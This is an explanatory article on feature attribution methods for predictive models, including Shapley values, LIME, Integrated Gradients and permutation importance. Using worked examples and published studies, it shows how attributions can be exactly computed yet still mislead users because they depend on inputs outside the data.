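# When a faithful feature attribution answers the wrong question

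## What a feature attribution computes

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, that divides up the credit for the model's output. If a model scores loan applications, an attribution might put −12 points on an applicant's credit history and +4 on income. Researchers developed such methods because neural networks and large collections of decision trees have too many parameters for anyone to tell from them what each input does. Lenders also use these methods to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders in the United States to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), many lenders run SHAP or LIME, two attribution methods explained below, and list the features with the highest scores.

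In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card at some point but had no training in machine learning. Each saw an attribution of this kind, a SHAP chart for "Alex", an applicant whose request for a higher card limit had received a score of 31 from a neural network. All nine correctly took the longest bars to be the most important features and the negative bars to be the ones that had lowered the score. The researchers then asked whether the score would rise or fall if one of Alex's values went up and the rest stayed the same. The chart doesn't show this, but four of the nine inferred an answer from the sign and size of the bars. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

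Increasing a feature that lowered an applicant's score will not necessarily raise the score. The feature may have lowered the score because its value was too high, as with a count of late payments. A model can also respond to a feature in unexpected ways. Cheon and colleagues trained a model on public credit data and found a rejected applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom the only change in income that led to approval was a cut of 581 or more. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes attributions as diagnostic because they concern the decision already made, while an applicant who wants a different decision needs something else.

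These readers wanted to know what to change, and they used Alex's chart as a stand-in for that. Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure used as a stand-in for a goal can stop reflecting that goal, especially once people pursue the measure itself.

### Models, data and support

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), and returns one number, such as a credit score, a probability of default or, in an image classifier, the score for one label. Each number in the list is a feature.

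The records a model receives come from a data distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of feature values. The support of that distribution is the set of combinations that can occur. (Much of the literature speaks of the "data manifold" instead.) A pregnant man is outside the support of any hospital's records. A 25-year-old with thirty years of credit history is also outside the support of real data, although each value is ordinary on its own.

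Training adjusts f until its outputs fit the recorded examples, all of which lie on the support. The trained f is a formula or a set of branching rules that a computer can evaluate on any list of numbers of the right length, and nothing in it marks where the support ends. Off the support, the output is whatever the fitted formula or rules happen to give. A decision tree that branches on sex and later on pregnancy will route a pregnant man to one of its endpoints and return the value stored there, with no warning that the input lies off the support.

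This matters in practice because attribution methods don't run models only on real records. To find out how much a feature contributes, they alter the input and observe how the output changes. The altered inputs, called comparison inputs from here on, may or may not describe things that could exist.

### The Shapley value

The best-known attribution rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Write v(S) for the profit when exactly the employees in the set S turn up. How much of the full profit is due to employee i? Shapley's answer is to let the employees arrive one at a time, credit each with the rise in profit at the moment of arrival,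 and average over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, with d employees:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The bracket on the right is the amount i adds when it joins S. The fraction on the left is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

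To apply this to a model, treat the features as the employees and the output as the profit. Take

f(a, b) = 3a + 2b + ab

and explain its output for a person with a = 1 and b = 1, which is 6. Suppose that an absent feature counts as 0. Then v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({a}) = f(1, 0) = 3, v({b}) = f(0, 1) = 2, and v({a, b}) = f(1, 1) = 6.

Two features can be added in two orders. If a is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and b then raises it from 3 to 6, so each gets 3. If b is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and a then raises it from 2 to 6, so b gets 2 and a gets 4. On average, a gets (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and b gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The formula gives the same result, since both fractions equal 1/2 when d = 2. Feature a gets full credit for the term 3a, b gets full credit for 2b, and they split the credit for ab equally, which adds 1 to the output only when both features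 are present.

The two attributions add up to 6, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Attributions that add up to the prediction minus the baseline output satisfy completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. The baseline is the reference against which the method compares the prediction. Shapley values always satisfy completeness because, in any one order of arrival, the successive changes in v add up to the value of the full set minus v(∅).

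Shapley also proved that only one rule is complete, gives equal credit to interchangeable players, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, and respects addition (the credits in a sum of two games are the sums of the credits in each). People who favour the method rely heavily on this uniqueness theorem. But the theorem takes v as given, so each game has its own unique Shapley value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that there are many ways to get from a model f to a game v, and that they yield very different attributions.

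Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of sets S doubles with every added feature. A loan record with 23 features has more than eight million sets, so software often uses a sample of them. Sampling introduces estimation error, but the difficulties that matter here would remain even if every attribution were exact.

### Three ways to leave a feature out

When an employee stays at home, the profit that day is a matter of fact. A model usually can't run with a feature absent. If f expects six numbers, its output on five of them is undefined. The worked example filled this gap by counting an absent feature as 0. That was a choice of value function, the rule that fixes what the output is taken to be when only some features count as known. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that asking how far a feature is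 responsible for an output makes sense only after one has specified what the input should be instead.

Most attributions in practice use one of three value functions. In the formulas, xₛ stands for the person's own values for the known features S, and the subscript −S marks the features outside S.

A **fixed baseline** sets v(S) = f(xₛ, x′₋ₛ), so absent features take their values from one reference input x′, such as all zeros, the average record or, for images, a black picture. The choice of x′ can greatly change the attributions. Chen and colleagues give a linear model of height, weight and gender with an all-zeros baseline. The attribution to gender for a male subject is 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, though the model and the man are the same. An average baseline avoids this problem, but it makes the reference person half male and half female, a value that no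 record contains. In lending, successful applicants provide a more natural reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each declined applicant with up to 50 real applicants who narrowly passed, and averages the results. The comparison inputs still combine feature values from the declined applicant and a successful one.

The **marginal** value function is v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ], where X is a record drawn at random from the data and E is the average over such draws. The absent features take their values from the random record, regardless of the known features' values. The resulting attributions are the average of the fixed-baseline attributions computed with each record in the data as the baseline. Many papers use the term "interventional" instead of "marginal".

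In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues give the marginal attribution for a linear model as φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its value minus the average. The readers of Alex's chart went astray because each bar shows only this product. A negative bar can mean a helpful feature (positive βᵢ) with a value below average, or a harmful feature (negative βᵢ) with a value above average.

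The **conditional** value function, also called "observational" or "on-manifold", is v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]. The random record X must agree with the person on the known features, S. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the most literal way to compute this, which is to discard every training record that differs from the person on any feature in S and average the model's output over the rest.

The marginal and conditional rules coincide when the features are statistically independent. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines its values by the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, it then assumes independent features, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal one. If the model is also linear, filling in the average record gives the same answer, so all three rules appear in one short derivation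 as successive approximations. Researchers still disagree about the marginal rule. Aas, Jullum and Løland argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) that it is a poor substitute for the conditional one, while Janzing and colleagues hold that it was the right choice all along.

The same small model shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose a and b are always equal, with half of all records at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The calculation for the person at (1, 1) is as follows.

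| Value function | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a, b}) | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 6 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Conditional | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under the marginal rule, v({a}) is the average of f(1, 0) = 3 and f(1, 1) = 6, because b = 0 in half the records. Under the conditional rule, a = 1 guarantees b = 1, so whichever feature is added first is credited with the whole increase from 3 to 6. Every row is complete and free of mistakes, but the fixed-baseline and marginal rows depend on f(1, 0) and f(0, 1), the outputs for two people who do not exist.

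### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME

The simplest attribution method that doesn't start from a game is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. It compares x with inputs arbitrarily close to it. For f(a, b) = 3a + 2b + ab, the rates are 3 + b and 2 + a, so at (1, 1) the gradient is (4, 3). The entries sum to 7 but the prediction is 6, so the gradient is not complete. It can also assign zero to a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

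Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to x and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The comparison inputs are the points on that line. They are dimmed copies of the original photograph when the baseline is a black picture. In the worked example they are the points (α, α), where the rates are 3 + α and 2 + α, and the averages are 3.5 and 2.5. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, Integrated Gradients is complete for any model smooth enough to integrate. It matches the Shapley value in this example, but not in general. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which determines the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference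 between the two "somewhat subjective".

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model f near an input x with a simpler one. LIME makes many altered copies of x, runs f on each, and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to x. The regression coefficients are the attributions.

LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the altered copies of the input. On the worked example, LIME gives coefficients of about 3.73 and 2.73 if the replacement value is 0, the four combinations are sampled equally often, and a copy with k replaced features has weight e⁻ᵏ. These coefficients sum to 6.46, so LIME is not complete in general. Weights that fall off more steeply move the coefficients towards 4 and 3, and flatter weights move them towards 3.5 and 2.5. Lundberg and Lee found the one weighting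 that makes this type of regression return exact Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP, a widely used part of the SHAP software, uses it.

How LIME makes altered copies depends on the type of data. For text, it deletes words or, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), replaces them with a placeholder. For images, it greys out patches. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure for tables of numbers, such as loan records. The software divides the range of each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For each new copy, it picks a random bin for every feature separately, then draws a value from within that bin. Because it draws age and credit history independently, a record can combine an age from the youngest quarter of applicants with a credit history from the longest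 quarter.

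## Faithful to what? Accuracy about the model and the user's question

An explanation that is true of its model is usually called "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing the explanation looks to people. People can't check faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who knew the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness that don't rely on human judgement. They also think complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation only approximates the model, so they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

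It is less clear what the "reasoning process" of a large formula is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that, in practice, researchers rely on assumptions they can test. One is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Another is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the words or pixels with the highest attributions should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and both turn out to be unreliable.

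### Misreporting, missing the question and being misread

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that explains a model's outputs by colouring parts of the text. It colours random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. People who use the system will get better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, because the correct ones come with sensible-looking explanations. Yet every explanation misrepresents the model, since the system picks the words and punctuation marks at random.

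An explanation can also be right about the model and still not bear on what the reader wanted to know. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that goes with blood pressure but not with age. Blood pressure itself depends on age, so a good model corrects the reading for the patient's age. One of their formulas fits this story after a change of sign. Let y be 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest, let a be 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones, and suppose that blood pressure, on a convenient scale, is p = y + a. Half the patients are old and half are ill, with no connection between the two. Then the model

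f(p, a) = p − a

is never wrong. Take a young patient who has the disease, with p = 1 and a = 0. The output is 1, against an average of 0.5. The marginal Shapley values, again coefficient times distance from the average, are 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 for blood pressure and −1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.5 for age. All the credit goes to age.

This is accurate, because a reading of 1 is average for the patients as a whole and indicates disease only after correcting for age. But a doctor who wants to know what the disease is associated with would conclude that it is youth, even though the disease is just as common among the old. Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem, because they give 0.25 to each feature. Haufe and colleagues call a feature like age a suppressor: it has no association with the target, but it helps the model remove irrelevant variation from a feature that is associated with the target.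 They list Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients among the methods that give credit to suppressors.

In other cases the explanation is correct but the reader draws the wrong conclusion about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers in which a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else. For example, a reviewer might find a film about the history of Iran interesting and be disappointed only that it was so short. A selector that has learned from human examples which words to highlight might in effect classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which happened to be associated with negative reviews in training,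 and then pass on only the word "disappointed". A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted would take it for the reason, though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the classification positive.

The review is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real classifiers of this kind. They trained a separate network to guess the classifier's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, it guessed correctly up to 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The positions carried information about the decision, which readers of a highlighted text would not expect. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor relied on the positions. They conclude that faithfulness is not enough, and that an explanation should also be "aligned", meaning that the process behind it matches the one readers imagine.

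The reader of the film review has a false belief about the model, but a doctor who understood the age attribution perfectly would still not know what the disease is associated with. In practice the two problems occur together, as they did for the readers of Alex's credit chart, even though Xuan and colleagues had told them to use only the information in the explanation. The researchers deliberately asked some questions that the explanation could answer and some that it could not.

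### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". If it were one definite quantity, good measures of it would agree, at least roughly. Everyone in the dispute wants an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of attribution scores does not determine which fact about the model it should get right. An attribution of 0.3 for a word has several possible readings, each of which needs a different test. It could mean that deleting the word would lower the output by 0.3, that the word matters more than another with 0.2, or merely that it is among the top few.

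They write such tests in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which comparisons the test makes, and each comparison ω pairs the original input x with an altered input x′. The assessment ℓ turns the model's outputs on x and x′ into a mark for the explanation. The rule A combines the marks into one score, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form, and the criteria differ only in ν, ℓ and A. One of the eight, faithfulness correlation, replaces random sets of features and, instead of averaging, computes the correlation across sets between the drop in output and the sum of the set's attributions.

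Three of the criteria are enough to show the conflict. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution φ as

INFD(φ) = E [ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

where I is a random alteration to the input. The term φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results, which gives the change in output that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared gap between this prediction and the actual change, so lower is better.

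*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines the other two criteria for a selected set of words R. Sufficiency is f(x) minus the output when only the words in R remain. Comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the output when the words in R are removed. A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected words alone nearly reproduce the original output, and high comprehensiveness, because the output drops sharply without them.

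Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive. It starts from 0.1, adds 0.6 if the review contains "superb" or "wonderful" (or both), and adds 0.2 if it contains "recommended". A review with all three words scores 0.9. Two explanations each select one word.

| Selected word | Output with this word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
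|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "recommended" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

"Superb" ranks first by sufficiency and "recommended" ranks first by comprehensiveness, because "superb" and "wonderful" can stand in for each other, so either is almost enough for the verdict and neither is necessary. All the numbers are exact, so more careful measurement would not resolve the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and three attributions in which a different attribution scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

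Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which words the test deletes. Occlusion gives each word the drop in the review's score when that word alone is deleted, which is 0 for "superb", 0 for "wonderful" and 0.2 for "recommended". Shapley values, with absent words deleted, are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the test deletes one word at random, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. If the test instead deletes either "recommended" or both words of praise together, with equal probability, the score drops by 0.2 or 0.6. The Shapley values predict both drops exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while occlusion's is (0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.18.

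Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Gradients minimise infidelity when the test changes single features by amounts approaching zero, occlusion does so when the test removes features one at a time, and Shapley values do so when it removes sets of features with a particular weighting. So a method can score best simply because the test alters inputs the same way the method does.

Shanklin and colleagues consider two other diagnoses of the disagreement. People might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, or they might agree on a quantity and measure it with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues reject both for the criteria they study, because every criterion checks an explanation against the model's outputs and each defines a different quantity exactly. Their evidence against rival concepts is weaker than it looks. The functional includes only criteria that judge an explanation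 by the model's outputs on x and x′. This excludes the view that faithfulness concerns the computation inside the network, so it is unsurprising that the remaining criteria share a standard. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to this family of measures, and they concede that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be matters of measurement error. Within those limits, the numerical cases support their conclusion. The purpose of an explanation has to determine what it should be accurate about, as they go on to show for the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants.

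### What users want to know

For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products, and compiled a bank of questions users might ask. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues proposed that product teams first collect such questions ("why", "what if", "how") and then choose an explanation technique to match. People mostly use feature attributions to answer one of four questions, and each requires different evidence to settle.

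A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. The answer depends on the model's outputs for records the applicant could bring about, such as the same application with a higher income or a smaller debt. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, formalise a simple version of this question for one feature. They ask whether, with the other features held fixed, the model's average output is higher over values somewhat above the current one or over values somewhat below it. Anyone who can run the model can compute this directly. However, the result concerns only the model's decision, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a change that improves the output may not change the real outcome, just as treating a symptom may not treat the disease.

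An auditor may ask whether the model uses a feature that it should ignore, such as an applicant's race or a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues interpret this as asking whether the output changes when that feature varies over some range and all other features stay fixed. A single change in the output shows that the formula responds to the feature. But "uses" can also mean that the model's outputs differ between groups of real people. In the blood pressure model, switching a patient's age while keeping the reading fixed changes the output by 1, yet the average output for actual patients is 0.5 for both young and old. The model takes age as an input to make its diagnosis independent of age. An auditor can compare how groups fare using outputs for real records, but testing the formula requires outputs for the switched records, many of which describe nobody.

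Developers want to know where a bug lies. In a survey published in *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, 53.5% of respondents named debugging and model improvement as a goal of their explanations, and 41.9% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Developers can check a suspicion about a bug fairly easily using the model's outputs. If a watermark seems to have caused a misclassification, they can run the model on the same image without the watermark, and on other images with the watermark pasted in. Attributions help developers decide what to suspect. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used attribution methods in the course of identifying a watermark that had misled a classifier. If the fault comes from the training data, developers will also have to examine that data, since the finished model's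 outputs won't show which records caused the fault.

Finally, a scientist may want to learn about the world, for instance which genes are involved in a disease. Model outputs alone cannot settle this. Outputs on real records show which features go with a high prediction, and comparing them with the recorded outcomes shows whether the predictions are accurate, but a causal conclusion needs an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. For the weaker question of association, Haufe and colleagues recommend a method called Pattern, which relates a fitted linear model's output to each feature separately across the data. In the blood pressure example, it correctly gives zero to age. They conclude that no single explanation can serve a regulator checking for discrimination, a physician looking for biologically irrelevant features and a developer who wants to prune unused inputs.

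### The argument and its weak points

The reasons why an exact attribution can mislead fit into three premises:

1. The model's outputs on the comparison inputs fix the attribution.
2. Training and testing constrain the model's outputs only on inputs like the data.
3. The user's question often concerns other inputs, or another quantity altogether.

It follows that an attribution can be exact while the inference that a user draws from it is wrong.

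For fixed-baseline and marginal Shapley values, premise 1 is true by construction. If two models agree on every comparison input, they receive the same attribution, however differently they behave elsewhere. But the premise does not hold for all methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that an attribution may depend on the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of alterations, or a "conservation rule". Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, follows a conservation rule as it passes a quantity backwards through a network's layers. Such methods can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Conditional Shapley values also depend on the data distribution, and gradient methods use rates of change.

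The premise therefore has to include outputs on comparison inputs and, for some methods, gradients, the data distribution or the network's internals. The user's inference still fails because, although a network's weights determine its output on every input, a list with one number per feature retains very little of that information.

Premise 2 is easiest to see in the earlier example where a and b are always equal. The models 3a + 2b + ab and 6a then give identical outputs on every record that can occur. Yet at (1, 1) the marginal Shapley values are 1.75 and 1.25 for the first model, and 3 and 0 for the second. If we assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, this difference would make the attribution method unfaithful. Its defenders can reply that the predictions are not the same, since the two models give 3 and 6 for the input (1, 0). That reply works only if "the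 same predictions" covers inputs that never occur.

The best objection to premise 2 is that simple models extrapolate predictably. Once the data have fixed a linear model's coefficients, they have fixed its output everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their negative results for a similar reason: most attribution methods identify such models correctly. The objection is sound when the model's form is that restricted and the features vary enough independently of each other. In the example with a and b, it fails even for linear models, because 6a, 6b and 3a + 3b fit the data equally well and only the training procedure determines which one results. Predictable outputs can also be meaningless. For a young patient with a reading of 2, a combination that never occurs, the blood pressure model returns 2 on a scale where 1 means that the disease is present. How neural networks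 and tree ensembles behave away from their data is an empirical question.

One objection to premise 3 is that some users do want to know about unusual inputs. An auditor who suspects that a model penalises women may want the output with only the applicant's sex switched, even if the resulting input describes a pregnant man. An engineer may want to know how a formula will handle strange data before anyone enters it. Both are asking partly about inputs off the support, so the marginal rule that Janzing and colleagues defend is a natural choice. Premise 3 allows for this, since it is qualified by "often". But these users still want particular outputs, while an attribution averages over many. In the earlier example, the young patient's blood pressure received an attribution of exactly 0, yet raising the reading by 1 without changing age raises the output by 1. An engineer who took the 0 to mean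 that the model ignores blood pressure would be wrong about the very kind of input used to calculate the attribution.

People make this inference in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote Liu and colleagues' study of clinical trials, which treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero as having no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

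## Attributions that depend on inputs that never occur

The models 3a + 2b + ab and 6a give the same output on every record that can occur, yet their marginal Shapley values differ. Such differences can be arbitrarily large, even with only two yes-or-no features.

Suppose again that the two features, this time called x₁ and x₂, are always equal, with half of all records at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The model returns f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. It also has outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), although no record ever has those values. Let a and b now stand for these outputs, so that f(1, 0) = a and f(0, 1) = b.

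To explain the output at (1, 1), the marginal rule needs four values:

- v(∅) = (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, the average output over real records.
- v({x₁}) = (a + 1)/2, because x₂ comes from a random record and is 0 half the time.
- v({x₂}) = (b + 1)/2, for the same reason.
- v({x₁, x₂}) = 1.

If x₁ arrives first, it raises the output by (a + 1)/2 − 1/2 = a/2. If it arrives after x₂, it raises the output by 1 − (b + 1)/2 = (1 − b)/2. The Shapley value is the average of the two, and the same steps give the value for x₂:

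φ₁ = (1 + a − b)/4

φ₂ = (1 − a + b)/4

The attributions add up to 1/2, the prediction minus the average output, so completeness holds for any a and b. The real outputs determine only this total, and how it is divided among the features depends on a − b.

| a | b | A formula with these outputs | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | x₁x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
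| 9 | 0 | 9x₁ − 8x₁x₂ | 2.5 | −2 |

No test on real data could distinguish these four models, yet depending on the model, x₂ gets all of the credit, half of it, none of it, or a negative amount four times as large as the total. Any split is possible, because choosing outputs with a − b = 4t − 1 gives x₁ a credit of t.

The attribution is also of little use for learning about the unused outputs, because it depends only on the difference between them. A model with a = b = 1000 gets the same attributions, 0.25 and 0.25, as the model with a = b = 0.

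In practice, a and b depend on the training procedure. A decision tree needs only one split here, and either feature works equally well. If the software picks x₁, the tree returns 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), which is the first row of the table. If it picks x₂, the result is the second row. A linear regression fitted to favor small coefficients produces (x₁ + x₂)/2, which gives each feature an attribution of 0.25.

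Someone who favours the marginal rule can accept all of this and reply that the formula x₁ does not contain x₂, so a credit of 0 for x₂ is right if the question is which inputs the formula uses. Conditional Shapley values, by contrast, are 0.25 for each feature in all four models, including the two that ignore a feature. This defence of the marginal rule works well for the first two rows. It works less well for the last, where the formula uses both features and the values 2.5 and −2 mostly reflect an output of 9 that never occurs.

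Attributions this lopsided also occur in real models. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression that included products of pairs of features on the Boston Housing data, a standard collection of 506 records with an average house value of about 22.5. The model explained about 92% of the variance in held-out records. For a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448. The SHAP values for access to highways went as low as about −400. One of the individual predictions used to calculate the 448 was −1000. A neural network and a random forest trained on the same data suffered much less from extrapolation overall, so accurate models don't always behave like this, but a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

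### Gradients that point away from the data

Now let the features vary continuously, with every record still on the line x₁ = x₂. Take any model f and add a multiple of the difference between the features:

g(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) + λ(x₁ − x₂)

The added term is zero on the line, so f and g make the same predictions for every real record. Their gradients still differ by (λ, −λ), because each partial derivative changes one feature alone, which moves the input off the line. If f is (x₁ + x₂)/2 and λ is 10, the gradient of f is (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient of g is (10.5, −9.5).

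Integrated Gradients has the same problem even when it uses only possible inputs. The straight path from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the data, so every point on it could be a real record, but the attributions for g are still 10.5 and −9.5. Keeping the comparison inputs on the support is therefore not enough for a method that uses rates of change.

The data do determine how fast the output changes along the line. Each gradient's entries add up to 1, so f and g rise equally when both features rise by the same small amount. More generally, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all the data but has any chosen gradient in directions leading away from the data. Projecting the gradient onto the directions along which the data vary removes the ambiguity. Here,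 it turns (10.5, −9.5) into (0.5, 0.5).

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose this as a standard for attributions in general. Some small changes to a photograph keep it realistic, while others turn it into an image no camera would produce. The directions that keep it realistic form the tangent space of the data at that image. Bordt and colleagues project an attribution onto the tangent space and divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole attribution. The result is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For the gradient (10.5, −9.5), it is about 0.05.

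Nobody knows the tangent space of real photographs, so the researchers had to estimate it or generate images for which they could calculate it. In one test, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, to generate handwritten digits of 1,024 pixels from only 10 numbers each. A list of random pixel scores would have a fraction of about 0.1 in the tangent space. The gradients of an ordinary classifier averaged 0.31, and multiplying each gradient entry by its pixel's value raised this to 0.40. Adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on images altered to mislead it, raised the average for plain gradients to 0.68.

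Participants in a user study compared pairs of attributions for the same digit. They picked the one with the larger fraction in the tangent space as more structured 315 times and the other one 143 times. When asked which attribution better highlighted the object in small colour photographs, they preferred gradients multiplied by pixel values to plain gradients by 217 to 36. Jacovi and Goldberg would class these as judgements of plausibility, because they concern how an attribution looks. Multiplying the gradient by the image also builds in some resemblance to the object.

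The stronger part of the case is a theorem by Bordt and colleagues, who construct a classification problem on which ordinary training produces a network with no test errors. The network's gradients lie along the data for almost half the inputs and at right angles to it for almost all the rest. A model can therefore have gradients that carry no information about realistic changes even if nobody has tampered with it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) attributes the success of adversarial training to making models respond less to changes that lead off the data than to changes along it. In the example with g, this means keeping λ small.

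Bordt and colleagues call alignment with the data necessary but not sufficient, since a random direction from the tangent space is perfectly aligned and has nothing to do with the model. An attribution must also depend on the model, and it should at least change when someone replaces the trained weights with random ones. They call alignment necessary because people can't make sense of changes that produce unnatural images, even if the model responds to them strongly. This argument is persuasive for a doctor reading an X-ray, but a security engineer who wants to know whether faint noise can flip the diagnosis needs the part of the gradient that the projection removes.

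### Shuffling a column

Analysts often want one number per feature for the whole model. The usual choice is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, runs the model again and records how much worse it does:

PIⱼ = average of L(y, f(x̃)) − average of L(y, f(x))

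Here y is the true outcome, x̃ is the record after feature j is shuffled, and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. Shuffling is meant to break the link between the feature and the outcome, but it also breaks the feature's links to the other features.

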